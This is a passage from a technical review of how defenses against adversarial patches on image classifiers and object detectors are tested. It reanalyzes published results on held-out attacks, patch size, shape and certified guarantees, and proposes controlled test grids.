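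They also changed two things at once by adding random noise to images with unseen patches. Accuracy with ViT features fell by about 6 more points, to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. On familiar patches, noise had lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. Noise could do more damage when the patch is unseen, but the familiar-patch figures come from VGG16 features, which could also explain the difference. Separating these explanations would require testing familiar and unseen patches, each with and without noise, on the same patch detector.

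### What the APDE split separates

The Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation dataset (APDE), which Zheng and colleagues built to test defenses for object detectors, is much more varied. It has 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors. They put each patch on 1,000 photographs from COCO and the pedestrian dataset INRIA-Person, making 94,000 images. Patches for hiding attacks go on every labelled person, and patches for appearing attacks go at random places in photographs without people.

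Eight of the 13 methods ran on all 11 detectors and produced 88 of the 94 patches, while the other five produced only six. Three of the eight are the same attack, T-SEA, with different rules for updating the pixels, and two more are versions of AdvTexture. If a tester holds out one version of T-SEA and trains on the others, the held-out patches still come from essentially the same attack as some of the training patches.

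Zheng and colleagues split the images 6:4, into 56,400 for training and 37,600 for testing. Each patch has 1,000 images, so if they had kept every patch entirely in one set, both numbers would be multiples of 1,000. They are not, so at least one patch appears in both sets. The numbers fit exactly if each of the 94 patches has 600 training images and 400 test images. A score on the ordinary test set therefore mostly or entirely measures performance on known patches in new images. Each photograph also recurs with many different patches, so anyone who reuses the dataset should split it by photograph as well as by patch.

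For their retraining experiment, however, Zheng and colleagues left three attack methods out of the training set: AdvCloak, AdvTshirt and one appearing attack. They retrained SAC and two defenses that detect patches as objects, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. The table shows AP@0.5 for people before and after retraining. The second column gives the average over five attacks in the training set.

| Defense | Five attacks in the training set | AdvCloak, held out | AdvTshirt, held out |
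|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

Retraining helped in all six held-out cases, which is good evidence that varied training patches can improve a defense against new attack methods. The amount of improvement depends on the defense: SAC went from almost useless against AdvCloak to nearly as good as it is against familiar attacks, while Ad-YOLO, retrained on the same dataset, barely improved. This difference shows up only on the held-out attacks, because the two retrained defenses perform almost equally well on the five familiar ones.

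Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all 21 combinations of three defenses and seven attacks, but 15 of those combinations involve attacks from the training set. The average gain is 9.6 points on those 15 and 28.7 on the six held-out combinations. SAC's gain on AdvCloak alone accounts for about a fifth of the total. Because the overall average mixes training-set and held-out attacks, it understates the gain on the held-out ones, which is the more interesting result.

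The held-out results also come from only three patches, two from AdvCloak and one from AdvTshirt. These patches were made with methods not used in training, and AdvCloak's are rectangular while T-SEA's are square. But they are meant to hide people, like most of the training patches, and Zheng and colleagues optimized them on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, two detectors also used to make training patches. The attacker did not adapt the patches to the retrained defenses.

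More kinds of training patch do not always help. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defenses on two older datasets, APRICOT (60 kinds of printed patch in 1,011 images) and GAP (25 kinds in 9,266 images). Retraining on APRICOT lowered NAPGuard's score from 52.21 to 43.85 on AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 on AdvTshirt. Retraining on GAP, despite its fewer kinds of patch, raised SAC's score from 4.17 to 63.19 on AdvCloak, most of the gain SAC got from APDE. The original NAPGuard was trained on GAP, so if retraining started from scratch, the APRICOT version had about a ninth as many training images. APRICOT and GAP differ in too many ways to tell whether the number of images, the kinds of patch or the printing caused these results.

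### PBCAT and the clothing textures

Li and colleagues claim more for PBCAT, their adversarial training method for object detectors. They trained on small patches and report robustness to "unseen physically realizable attacks", namely adversarial textures on clothing.

During training, PBCAT picks a square region at a random place in an object's bounding box. The region's side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, so it covers 16% of a square box. PBCAT cuts the region into 64 small squares and keeps the half where changing the pixels would affect the loss most, so strong changes cover about 8% of the box. On average, half the boxes get such a patch. PBCAT also adds faint adversarial noise to the entire image, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the full range.

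Li and colleagues rendered a 3D figure in clothes with one of two adversarial textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. They optimized the textures against each defended detector, then placed the figure in 130 scenes not used in that optimization. PBCAT scored 60.2 AP on AdvTexture and 56.4 on AdvCaT, compared with 0.2 and 0.3 for the undefended detector. The best earlier method, AdvOD, which trains on faint noise without patches, scored 30.5 and 39.6.

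The textures are new in that PBCAT's training included neither these attack methods nor strong changes over such a large part of a person. The faint noise used in training did cover whole people, though, and Li and colleagues added it because they expected training on patches alone to fail against large textures. By Kang and colleagues' definition, these attacks were not unforeseen, since Li and colleagues designed the method with them in mind.

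Li and colleagues also compared different versions of PBCAT on the same three attacks they used for the main result, and they name no separate attack for tuning the settings. The third attack, AdvPatch, is an ordinary patch that hides a person. The table combines figures from the main comparison and from the tests of individual settings, including one from the paper's appendix.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
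|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise alone (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT, 64 small squares, half kept | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| PBCAT, 64 small squares, 70% kept | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| PBCAT, 16 small squares, half kept | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| The same, region's side 1.5 times as long | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
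| The same, region's side twice as long | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

(In two of their comparisons, Li and colleagues print 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method on AdvTexture.)

Training on square patches alone barely helped against the textures and did not even help against AdvPatch. This is a strong argument against assuming that a patch-trained model will resist other patches, let alone other kinds of attack. Adding noise greatly improved the results on AdvPatch, but on the textures this combination still scored lower than AdvOD's noise alone. The method clearly beat AdvOD on all three attacks only when Li and colleagues also selected the most sensitive small squares.

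Training on larger patches did not work either. Doubling the side length of the region quadrupled its area and lowered the scores on all three attacks, with the AdvTexture score falling from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues guess that such large patches destroy too much information about the object, or that the model lacks the capacity to learn from them. A developer who trains on larger patches to defend against them may end up with a defense that is worse at every size, and only a test across sizes would reveal this.

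The last five rows also indicate how much the choice of settings might have added to the main result. A developer who had never seen the textures and picked the version with the best score on AdvPatch would have chosen 16 small squares and the 1.5-times region. That version scored 49.1 on AdvTexture, still far above AdvOD's 30.5, but 38.5 on AdvCaT, slightly below AdvOD's 39.6. Li and colleagues may have chosen their settings for reasons other than the texture scores, and they did not test every combination. Still, PBCAT's advantage on AdvTexture looks secure, while its advantage on AdvCaT could depend on settings that happened to suit that texture.

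Results on other detectors make it less likely that tuning explains everything. Li and colleagues also trained two detectors with different designs, FCOS and DN-DETR, using a smaller region and weaker patches. On both detectors, PBCAT beat AdvOD against both textures, by 8 to 57 points. But the absolute scores varied widely. On AdvTexture, FCOS reached 55.1 and DN-DETR only 16.8, so the main result of 60.2 is a poor guide to how another detector would score.

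Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT on unseen attacks, using patches made by two other methods. It scored 90.9 against T-SEA and 86.3 against NatPatch. They had optimized both patches on the undefended detector, so the scores may be high partly because the patches transferred poorly, as may also be true for the vision transformers on ImageNet-Patch. A more convincing test would choose an attack published after the PBCAT models and optimize it directly against them, without retraining them.

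## Choosing the range of patch areas

Before testing a defense on patches larger than those it was trained on, a tester has to choose how to measure size. Papers give a patch's size in pixels, as a share of the image, or relative to the attacked object, and two patches that are equal by one measure can differ severalfold by another.

### Converting between pixels, image and object

Suppose a person's bounding box measures 100×240 pixels in a 416×416 image, which gives it a diagonal of 260 pixels. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier attacks on person detectors and makes the side of its standard patch 0.2 times the diagonal, or 52 pixels here. The patch covers 2,704 pixels, which is 11.3% of the box but 1.6% of the image. A patch with sides 1.5 times as long, or 78 pixels, covers 25.4% of the box and 3.5% of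 the image.

The share of the box also depends on the box's proportions. If the patch's side is c times the diagonal and the box is r times as tall as it is wide, then

share of box = c² (r + 1/r)

With c = 0.2, the patch covers 8% of a square box, 11.3% of the box above (r = 2.4) and 17% of a box four times as tall as it is wide. The patch therefore hides about twice as much of a very slim standing figure as of a crouching one.

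Suppose the person now walks away from the camera until the box measures 50×120 pixels. A patch printed on their shirt shrinks too, from 52 to 26 pixels on each side. It still covers 11.3% of the box, but only 0.4% of the image. If the tester instead keeps the patch at 52 pixels, it covers 45% of the box, and the test becomes much harder even though the stated patch size hasn't changed.

The next table applies four published settings to the 100×240 person.

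| Setting | Side in pixels | Share of box | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of the diagonal (Zhang and colleagues) | 52 | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.28 of the diagonal (Li and colleagues) | 73 | 22.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 of the box's width (Chiang and colleagues) | 80 | 26.7% | 3.7% |
| 100 pixels, whatever the object (Liu and colleagues) | 100 | 41.7% | 5.8% |

(Li and colleagues' PBCAT makes strong changes to only half of its region.) Each of these is an ordinary patch in its own paper, but a defense trained on the first and tested on the third would face a patch with 2.4 times the area it was trained on.

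The most important unit depends on how the defense works. SAC, Liu and colleagues' patch-removal defense, searches for squares with sides of 25 to 125 pixels. Under the 0.2 rule, a person whose box has a diagonal below 125 pixels, such as a 48×115-pixel box, wears a patch smaller than SAC's smallest square, even though the patch is the standard size relative to the person.

For classifiers, the safest unit is usually the percentage of the image the patch covers, because it doesn't change when the image is enlarged. CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, and most certified defenses enlarge them to 224×224 first. A 5×5 patch on the original becomes a 35×35 patch, but still covers 2.4% of the image. Padding does change the percentage. If a pipeline pads a 640×480 photograph to a square, a patch that covered 2% of the photograph covers 1.5% of the model's input. The tester should therefore measure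 area on the model's input and report the patch's side length in pixels alongside it.

### Enlarging the patch on a defended detector

Zhang and colleagues suspected that defenses looked good partly because nearly everyone tested them at one patch size. They tested this on feature norm clipping (FNC), whose design does not depend on patch size. A convolutional detector describes each region of an image by a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and the length (norm) of this vector tends to be unusually large where there is an adversarial patch. FNC shortens any vector that exceeds a maximum length.

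One study added FNC to Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, and attacked it with AdvPatch on the INRIA-Person photographs. The side of the patch ranged from the standard length, 0.2 of the diagonal, to 1.5 times that length, so the area grew by a factor of up to 2.25. At each size, the study tested patches of random pixels, patches optimized on the undefended detector, and adaptive patches optimized on the detector with FNC.

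At the standard patch size, the undefended detector scored 37.30 AP, while the detector defended with FNC scored above 53.01 AP against every kind of patch, including adaptive ones. As the patches grew, the defended detector stayed above 60 AP against patches made for the undefended detector, but its score against adaptive patches dropped quickly. At 1.5 times the standard side length, that score was no longer significantly different from the undefended detector's.

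A tester who only enlarged the patch or only adapted it would have missed this failure. FNC keeps an advantage of at least 15 points against adaptive patches at the standard size, and it stays above 60 AP against larger patches that were not re-optimized. Its benefit disappears only when the patch is both larger and adaptive, which is a good reason to combine the two changes in the same experiment.

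Most of the extra loss from the larger adaptive patches must come from what was on them, rather than from their hiding more of each person. Non-adaptive patches at 1.5 times the side hid exactly as much, yet the defended detector still scored above 60. A plausible explanation is that a larger patch reaches more feature vectors, so its total effect can be large even when FNC limits each vector.

Zhang and colleagues stored every patch at 300×300 pixels, whatever its size on the person, "to keep the dimension of the attack solution space the same". This meant the optimizer always had 270,000 values to adjust (300 × 300 pixels in three colours). If the resolution had grown with the patch, larger patches might have done better because the optimizer had more values to adjust, or worse because the same number of optimization steps was no longer enough.

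The control is imperfect because a larger patch can still show finer detail. In a 416×416 image, the patch on the person from the example shrinks to 52×52 or 78×78 pixels, so the detector receives 2,704 or 6,084 patch pixels instead of 90,000. The finer detail is probably part of what makes large patches dangerous in practice, so a tester doesn't need to remove it. But the experiment then doesn't separate the effect of covering more of the person from the effect of having more visible pixels.

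The sweep stops at the patch size where FNC no longer helps. It covers only one defense, one detector and one attack, so it doesn't show that other defenses fail at the same size. Zhang and colleagues considered larger boards unnatural for a person to carry and turned to printed clothing instead.

### Finding a large patch and recovering from it

Zheng and colleagues tested patch-removing defenses on patches of different sizes in APDE, their benchmark for detector defenses. AP@0.5 for people was lower with larger patches, even though the defenses outlined those patches more accurately.

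The two results are consistent, because removing a patch doesn't restore what it covered. Blanking out the 78-pixel patch from the example leaves a quarter of the person's box empty, even if the defense outlines the patch perfectly. A detector may miss the person because of that empty area or because the defense left part of the patch in place, and the tester can't tell which from AP alone.

A grey control patch of the same size and position can. Let U be the undefended detector's AP under the adversarial patch, C its AP under the grey patch, and D the defended detector's AP under the adversarial patch. The share of the avoidable damage that the defense undoes is then

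recovered share = (D − U) / (C − U)

Suppose that at a small size U = 30, C = 80 and D = 70, and at a large size U = 10, C = 50 and D = 42. The defended AP has fallen from 70 to 42, but the recovered share is 80% both times, so the defense works as well as before on a harder problem. If D were 18 at the large size, the share would be 20%, and the defense would have failed. (A defense that redraws the hidden area, or a model that has learned to cope with partly hidden people, can exceed 100%.)

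Averages over mixed patch sizes can hide poor performance on small patches. Zheng and colleagues score how well a defense outlines a patch by the intersection over union of the true and predicted patch regions, and they average this score in two ways. The first adds up the pixels of all images before dividing, and the second takes the mean of the per-image scores. If a defense finds 5,400 of the 6,000 pixels of a large patch in one image and 60 of the 600 pixels of a small patch in another, with no false alarms, the pooled score is 5,460/6,600, or 83%, but the per-image mean is only 50%.

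The pooled score was higher for SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. It was lower for PAD, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to PAD's tendency to mark large areas of background as patch. Testers who report outlines should give both scores or, preferably, a separate score for each patch size.

### What certified defenses guarantee

Certified defenses for classifiers specify patch size more strictly than most other defenses because their proofs depend on it, and their tests use a few customary values. Following earlier work, Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with squares covering 1, 2 and 3% of an ImageNet image and 0.4 and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. Lyu and colleagues used the same five values for CertMask four years later. On a 224×224 image, squares covering 1, 2 and 3% have sides of about 22, 32 and 39 pixels. The 50×50 squares of ImageNet-Patch are larger, covering 4.98% of the image,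 so a certificate for 3% gives no guarantee against even these ready-made patches.

In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues give the patch's side length instead of its area. On 224×224 inputs, they tested squares with sides of 16 and 32 pixels, which cover 0.5% and 2.0% of the image, so the larger is the customary 2% patch. The table gives their certified accuracy on clean ImageNet images, in percent. PatchCURE, like MRCert, masks parts of the image, while VOT combines predictions made on narrow strips of it.

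| Defense | 16 pixels (0.5%) | 32 pixels (2.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 63.5 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | 57.8 | 39.5 |
| VOT | 50.9 | 41.2 |

MRCert is 6.9 points ahead of VOT at the smaller patch size and 1.7 points behind at the larger one, so a ranking based on only one of these sizes would depend on which was tested.

Unlike PatchCURE, MRCert can also certify images that already carry a patch. Zhou and colleagues measure this by the share of images that MRCert is guaranteed to label correctly and certify even after an attack. That share fell from 38.7% to 15.6%, a much steeper drop than for the ordinary certificate. They also attacked 500 ImageNet images directly. The undefended classifier got 14.6% of them right with a 16-pixel patch and none with a 32-pixel patch, while MRCert got 62.4% and 49.0%. Because the undefended classifier already gets every image wrong at a patch area of about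 2%, larger patches can only reveal differences between defenses against this attack.

A certificate for a 32-pixel patch also covers smaller ones, because any mask that hides the large square hides every patch inside it. It doesn't cover a patch of 33 pixels. PatchCleanser's geometry shows what goes wrong. For n pixels along one side of the image, an estimated patch side p and k mask positions per axis, Xiang and colleagues space the masks s pixels apart and make them m pixels wide, with

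s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 224, p = 32 and their default k = 6, this gives s = 33 and m = 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers pixels 33 to 96. A 32-pixel patch always fits under one of the masks. But a 33-pixel patch on pixels 32 to 64 sticks out of the first mask by one column on the right and out of the second by one column on the left.

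No mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch in about 4% of its possible positions, counting both horizontal and vertical shifts. For a 48-pixel patch, which covers 4.6% of the image, this rises to 67%. The certificate does not hold for either size because the attacker can choose the position. The practical risk differs greatly, though, because an uncovered strip one pixel wide will seldom change a label, while a strip of up to 16 pixels might. Certified accuracy at 32 pixels does not measure how fast actual accuracy falls for larger patches.

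The curves of certified accuracy against patch size in these papers don't measure how a defense set for a 32-pixel patch performs against a 64-pixel one. Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy of 62.1% for a 2% patch, 46.1% for a 64×64 patch (8.2% of the image) and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch (25%), but they built a new set of masks for each size. Their curve therefore shows what PatchCleanser can guarantee when the defender knows the patch size in advance.

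A cautious defender can prepare for a larger patch than expected. Xiang and colleagues found that overestimating a 32×32 patch's area by up to four times barely changed clean accuracy but gradually lowered certified accuracy. Because the certificate depends only on the masks and the clean image, their curve of certified accuracy by patch size shows the loss. Preparing for a 64×64 patch when the real one is 32×32 gives 46.1% certified accuracy instead of 62.1%.

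Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask's certified accuracy is about 66.8% at a patch size of 130 pixels, where PatchCleanser's is close to zero, and they present this as valuable when the patch size is unknown. But CertMask's proof assumes a known size, and they leave unknown sizes to future work. The 66.8% is also hard to reconcile with their finding that certified accuracy was only 62% with masks 120 pixels wide, since a 130-pixel patch requires even wider masks.

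The same limit applies to defenses that guarantee an alarm instead of a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees detection of harmful patches only "up to a given size". *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls it impractical that masking defenses need the patch's shape and size in advance, and proposes a method that builds its test images without that information. Its experiments still use a single square patch.

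### Mistakes in stated areas

A paper that misstates a patch size can mislead even careful readers. PatchMap, a study of patch positions by Kimhi and colleagues, says that a 10×10 patch covers "barely 2 %" of a 224×224 image. The correct figure is 100/50,176, or about 0.2%. The paper's own table gives 1.25% for a 25×25 patch, so a smaller patch can't cover 2%. The abstract also describes small patches as covering "as little as 2%", probably because of the same error.

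A tenfold error in patch area matters when comparing papers. Kimhi and colleagues report that the 10×10 patch, in well-chosen places, fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. A reader looking for a defense against this attack might turn to the 2% column of a certified defense, which covers patches of 32×32 pixels. The attack is more impressive than the paper suggests, since it needed only a tenth of the stated area.

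Confusing side length with area is more common. Xiang and colleagues describe their 112×112 patch as half of the image size, but only its side is half as long as the image's, so it covers a quarter of the image. Chiang and colleagues tested patches "50% smaller" and "12.5% larger" than the trained one. They probably also meant the side, because the trained patch was 80% of the person's width, and a 12.5% increase makes that exactly 90%. If so, the smaller patch had a quarter of the trained patch's area, not half. A tester can prevent all these mistakes by computing the area from the mask and reporting it with every result.

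### Choosing the sizes to test

PatchMap shows how much results can change between two patch sizes. The table gives each model's misclassification rate with the "plate" patch from ImageNet-Patch at random positions, counting only images the model classifies correctly without a patch.

| Model | 50×50 (4.98%) | 25×25 (1.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 22% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 19% |
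| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 11% |

ResNet-18 is the most vulnerable model at the larger size and MobileNet-V2 at the smaller one. Adversarial training cuts ResNet-50's error by about two fifths at 1.25%, but hardly helps at 4.98%. Part of the drop from left to right may have occurred because Kimhi and colleagues shrank finished 50×50 patches, which Pintor and colleagues had made without varying the scale. To measure the effect of area, a tester should optimize new patches at each size, using the same optimization resolution, number of steps and number of restarts.

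The first size to test is the one the defense was trained on. If the defense does badly there, something is wrong with the setup or with the published result, and scores at other sizes mean little. If the defense was trained on several sizes, the test should include at least one size between them, to show whether the defense works across the range or only at the sizes it was trained on.

Sizes below the trained one also belong in the grid, since Chiang and colleagues' defense did worse on smaller patches too. *AutoDetect* (2025) describes a detector for training images that an attacker has poisoned by adding a patch. The detector examines each image in slices of 25×25 pixels. For one of three patches, detection was best at 25×25 and slightly worse at 30×30, but barely worked at 15×15 and 10×10. A 10×10 patch fills at most 16% of a slice, so averaging over the slice probably dilutes its signal.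 For another patch, a banana, detection was best at the largest sizes, so a tester can't assume that defenses always do worse on the same side of their design size.

Beyond the trained size, it makes sense to increase the area by a constant factor, because adding a fixed number of pixels changes a small patch much more than a large one. Doubling the area of a square patch multiplies its side by about 1.4. The grid ends at the size where a control patch alone hides the object, since no defense can be expected to recognize an object that isn't visible.

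The patch area at which classification becomes impossible has to be measured. *PatchGuard* (2020) shows five photographs in which a 96×96 block, 18.4% of the image, covers the whole object and makes classification "almost impossible". But it also reports that its defense provably classified 50.7% of ImageNette's test images correctly with a patch of that size anywhere in the image. ImageNette has only ten classes, so the surroundings may often be enough to tell them apart. With 1,000 classes, the limit will usually be a smaller patch.

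A reasonable rule is to stop at the first size where a grey patch, placed by the same position rule, halves the undefended model's clean score. The exact threshold matters less than choosing it before seeing any results for the defense, because otherwise the grid can end just before the defense starts to fail. For a classifier trained on squares of 2% and 6% of a 224×224 image, the grid could look like this:

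| Side in pixels | Share of image | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.0% | Below the trained range |
| 32 | 2.0% | Trained size |
| 45 | 4.0% | Between the trained sizes |
| 55 | 6.0% | Trained size |
| 78 | 12.1% | Twice the largest trained area |
| 110 | 24.1% | Four times, if the grey patch allows it |

For detectors, the patch areas in the grid should scale with the object's size. Starting from the 0.2 rule and changing the area by factors of two gives sides of 37, 52, 74 and 104 pixels on the 100×240 person. The 104-pixel patch is wider than the person's box, so the person could not wear it on the chest. Because people appear at many distances, each relative size produces a wide range of pixel sizes, so the tester should also break the results down by the patch's side in pixels. A defense with a fixed window or a fixed list of sizes may do well on people near the camera and fail on those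 further away.

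## Choosing patch shapes and the number of patches

A strip and a square that cover the same number of pixels can pose very different problems for a defense. To measure the effect of shape, a tester has to keep the area fixed, because changing the area alone can change the score a lot. The total area also has to stay fixed when the number of patches changes. Adding a second patch of the same size doubles the attacked area, so a drop in the score could come from the number of patches or from the extra pixels.

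### Designs with equal area

All the designs in the table cover the same area as the 50×50 square of ImageNet-Patch, about 5% of a 224×224 image.

| Design | Pixels | Side of the smallest upright square that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| One 50×50 square | 2,500 | 50 |
| One 25×100 strip | 2,500 | 100 |
| One disc of radius 28.2 | about 2,500 | 57 |
| Four 25×25 squares | 2,500 | 25 for each |

The last column matters most for certified defenses. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) points out that a certificate for a square also holds for any shape that fits inside it. But no other shape with the same area fits inside the square, so the certificate never covers a test that changes the patch's shape and keeps its area. The largest disc that a 50×50 certificate covers has a radius of 25 pixels and an area of 1,963 pixels, compared with 2,500 for the square.

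A strip can also cause trouble for a defense that finds it perfectly. SAC, the patch-removal defense by Liu and colleagues, compares candidate squares with the patch's outline. It first accepts squares that differ from the outline by up to 10% of the square's area (γ = 0.1), then raises γ in steps until some square qualifies. For a perfectly outlined 50×50 patch, squares qualify at once, and together they black out about 2,900 pixels. For a 25×100 strip outlined just as well, the closest candidate is a 100×100 square, which differs in 7,500 of its 10,000 pixels, so nothing qualifies until γ reaches 0.78. Because such a square can shift 75 pixels across the strip and still contain all of it, the qualifying squares together black out almost 20,000 pixels, about eight times the strip's area, and hide any object underneath.

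For a fair comparison, the tester should optimize a new patch for each shape, as with size, because reshaping a finished square patch damages its pattern. The tester should measure area by counting the ones in the mask, since a disc drawn on a pixel grid rarely has exactly the area of the ideal circle. The centre of a strip must stay at least 50 pixels from the edges its ends face, while the centre of the square can come within 25. If each shape uses its full range of positions, position changes along with shape, so it is better to draw every centre from the strip's range. Strips should also be tested both upright and level, because on a standing person an upright strip runs along the body and a level one cuts across it.

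### Testing square-trained defenses on other shapes

Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran an early controlled test of shape. For each patch position, their certified defense lets every pixel of the patch vary over its full range and computes the range of values that each unit in the network could take (interval bound propagation). If the true class still has the highest score in the worst case, no patch at that position can change the label. An image is certified only if this holds at every position.

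They trained models with square patches and then computed certificates for other shapes with the same number of pixels. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 46.7 | 68.1 | 70.2 |
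| MNIST | 25 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |

Chiang, Ni and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good, with losses of at most 5% in most cases on MNIST and at most 6% on CIFAR-10. That description fits the diamonds and parallelograms, which are compact like the square. But on MNIST, certified accuracy drops by 27 points, or almost half, for the 25-pixel line. This line crosses nearly the whole image, so it can probably cut through or alter an entire digit. On CIFAR-10, the loss for the 16-pixel rectangle is 7.9 points, which is also larger than they say.

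The rectangle column is not a strict equal-area comparison, because some of the rectangles had slightly more pixels than the square and the table reports the worst result among several rectangles. The figures are all lower bounds, and training tightened the bounds for squares only. A lower figure for lines therefore means that the proof fails more often, and actual attacks with lines might do less damage than the table suggests.

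A defender can instead prepare for many shapes in advance. Xiang and colleagues prepared PatchCleanser for every rectangle that covers up to 1% of a 224×224 image, or about 502 pixels. Six larger rectangles are enough to contain all of these thousands of shapes: 5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5. For example, a patch between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 wide, so it fits inside the 23×38 rectangle. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any rectangle of up to 1% and 68.2% against a 1% square alone. Part of the 18-point difference comes from using only six rectangles. Each contains between 780 and 1,120 pixels, so the certificate also covers many patches larger than 1%.

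Tests with actual attacks have mostly found that defenses cope well with new shapes. Liu and colleagues trained SAC on squares, then tested it against adaptive attacks using rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses of about the same pixel count. They report strong robustness against all five shapes. SAC's final mask combines the squares with the raw output of its outlining network, so it can also cover parts of a patch that extend beyond the squares. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a similar test of a defense that examines a scene over several steps. The defense was trained on rectangles and beat the other methods compared on several new shapes, each covering 4% of the image.

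*AdvScene* (2026) finds that, in reconstructed 3D scenes, switching between round and square patches affects an attack less than changing the patch's size. This is plausible, but replacing a square with a disc is about the smallest change of shape a tester can make. The MNIST results suggest that a long, thin patch is more likely to reveal a weakness.

An attacker can also optimize the patch's outline. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) fills a patch with one fixed colour, such as white, and optimizes only its shape. Plain rectangles, ellipses, triangles and stars of similar area left a detector's confidence at about 93% to 95%, while the optimized outline cut it to 15.9%. These patches had no adversarial pattern inside, so the result doesn't show how much a better outline would add to a patch that has one. Still, good scores on familiar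 shapes can't be taken as a worst case over all shapes.

### Why APDE's shape table does not isolate shape

APDE, the benchmark for detector defenses, reports results by patch shape, but each shape comes from a different attack. The table below lists six of the nine defenses and their AP@0.5 for people.

| Defense | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog shape (UPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
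| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 |
| LGS | 67.30 | 30.56 | 56.27 | 71.56 |
| Jedi | 62.98 | 35.24 | 69.24 | 67.24 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 |
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that NAPGuard does worse against irregular shapes than against squares and rectangles, which they attribute to its rectangular boxes and its training on only rectangular patches. Their results support this conclusion only for the square, where NAPGuard scores 3 to 4 points higher than on the circle and the dog. On the rectangle it scores 52.21, more than 20 points lower than on either of those shapes.

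The explanation is also weaker than it sounds, because a box drawn around a disc removes the whole disc and hides only 27% more area than the disc. A tilted rectangle should be a bigger problem, since an upright box around a 25×100 strip at 45° covers about three times the strip's area.

All nine defenses score lowest on the rectangle, including LGS and Jedi, which look for steep pixel changes and high entropy rather than an outline. The most likely reason is that AdvCloak is a stronger attack than the others or that its patches are larger. Zheng and colleagues give neither the patch areas nor the undefended detector's scores for these attacks, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. The circle's scores are also hard to interpret because its target was set to "person". That suits an appearing attack, but a patch that makes a detector report people may do little to hide the person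 wearing it.

Shape is probably not the main reason SAC scored only 4.17 in the table. SAC remained effective against rectangular patches in Liu and colleagues' own test, where the area and attack method stayed the same. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC without any AdvCloak patches, its score on them rose to 71.29. The problem seems to have been an unfamiliar pattern rather than an unfamiliar outline, although some of the new training patches may also have been rectangular.

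A small experiment could separate the two explanations. The tester would use T-SEA and AdvCloak to each make a square patch and a rectangular patch, all of equal area and against the same detector. If SAC fails only on the two AdvCloak patches, the attack method matters, and if it fails only on the two rectangular patches, the shape matters.

A full test of shape would use the same attack method and images for every shape, and optimize each patch against the defended detector. It would also report the recovered share for each shape, because a horizontal strip may hide more of a person than a square does.

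### Training on rectangles and testing on eyeglass frames

Wu and colleagues tested their defense on two attacks they had not used in training. On faces, they trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the image, each placed where a grey rectangle raised the model's loss the most. They then tested with eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5% of the image and always sit on the eyes. On traffic signs, they trained with one rectangle covering about 5% of the image and tested with a fixed set of several small stickers on stop signs. Area, position and optimizer changed along with shape, and on the signs the number of patches changed too. Some of these changes, especially the smaller area of the frames, make the test easier. The good results show that training on rectangles can prepare a model for realistic attacks of another form, but they don't show how much the shape mattered.

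In the stop-sign experiment, Wu and colleagues trained some models on 7×7 squares and others on 10×5 rectangles, which have almost the same area. Against 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the undefended model got 25% of the signs right. The best square-trained model got 90.5% right, and the matching rectangle-trained model got 82.5%. Wu and colleagues call the square significantly more effective, but the test set had only 40 stop signs. With 20 optimization steps per training patch instead of 30, the rectangle did better, at 85% compared with 79% for the square.

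### Changing the number of patches

Zheng and colleagues also tested defenses against one, two and three T-SEA patches. The table shows some of their results on the detector YOLOv3.

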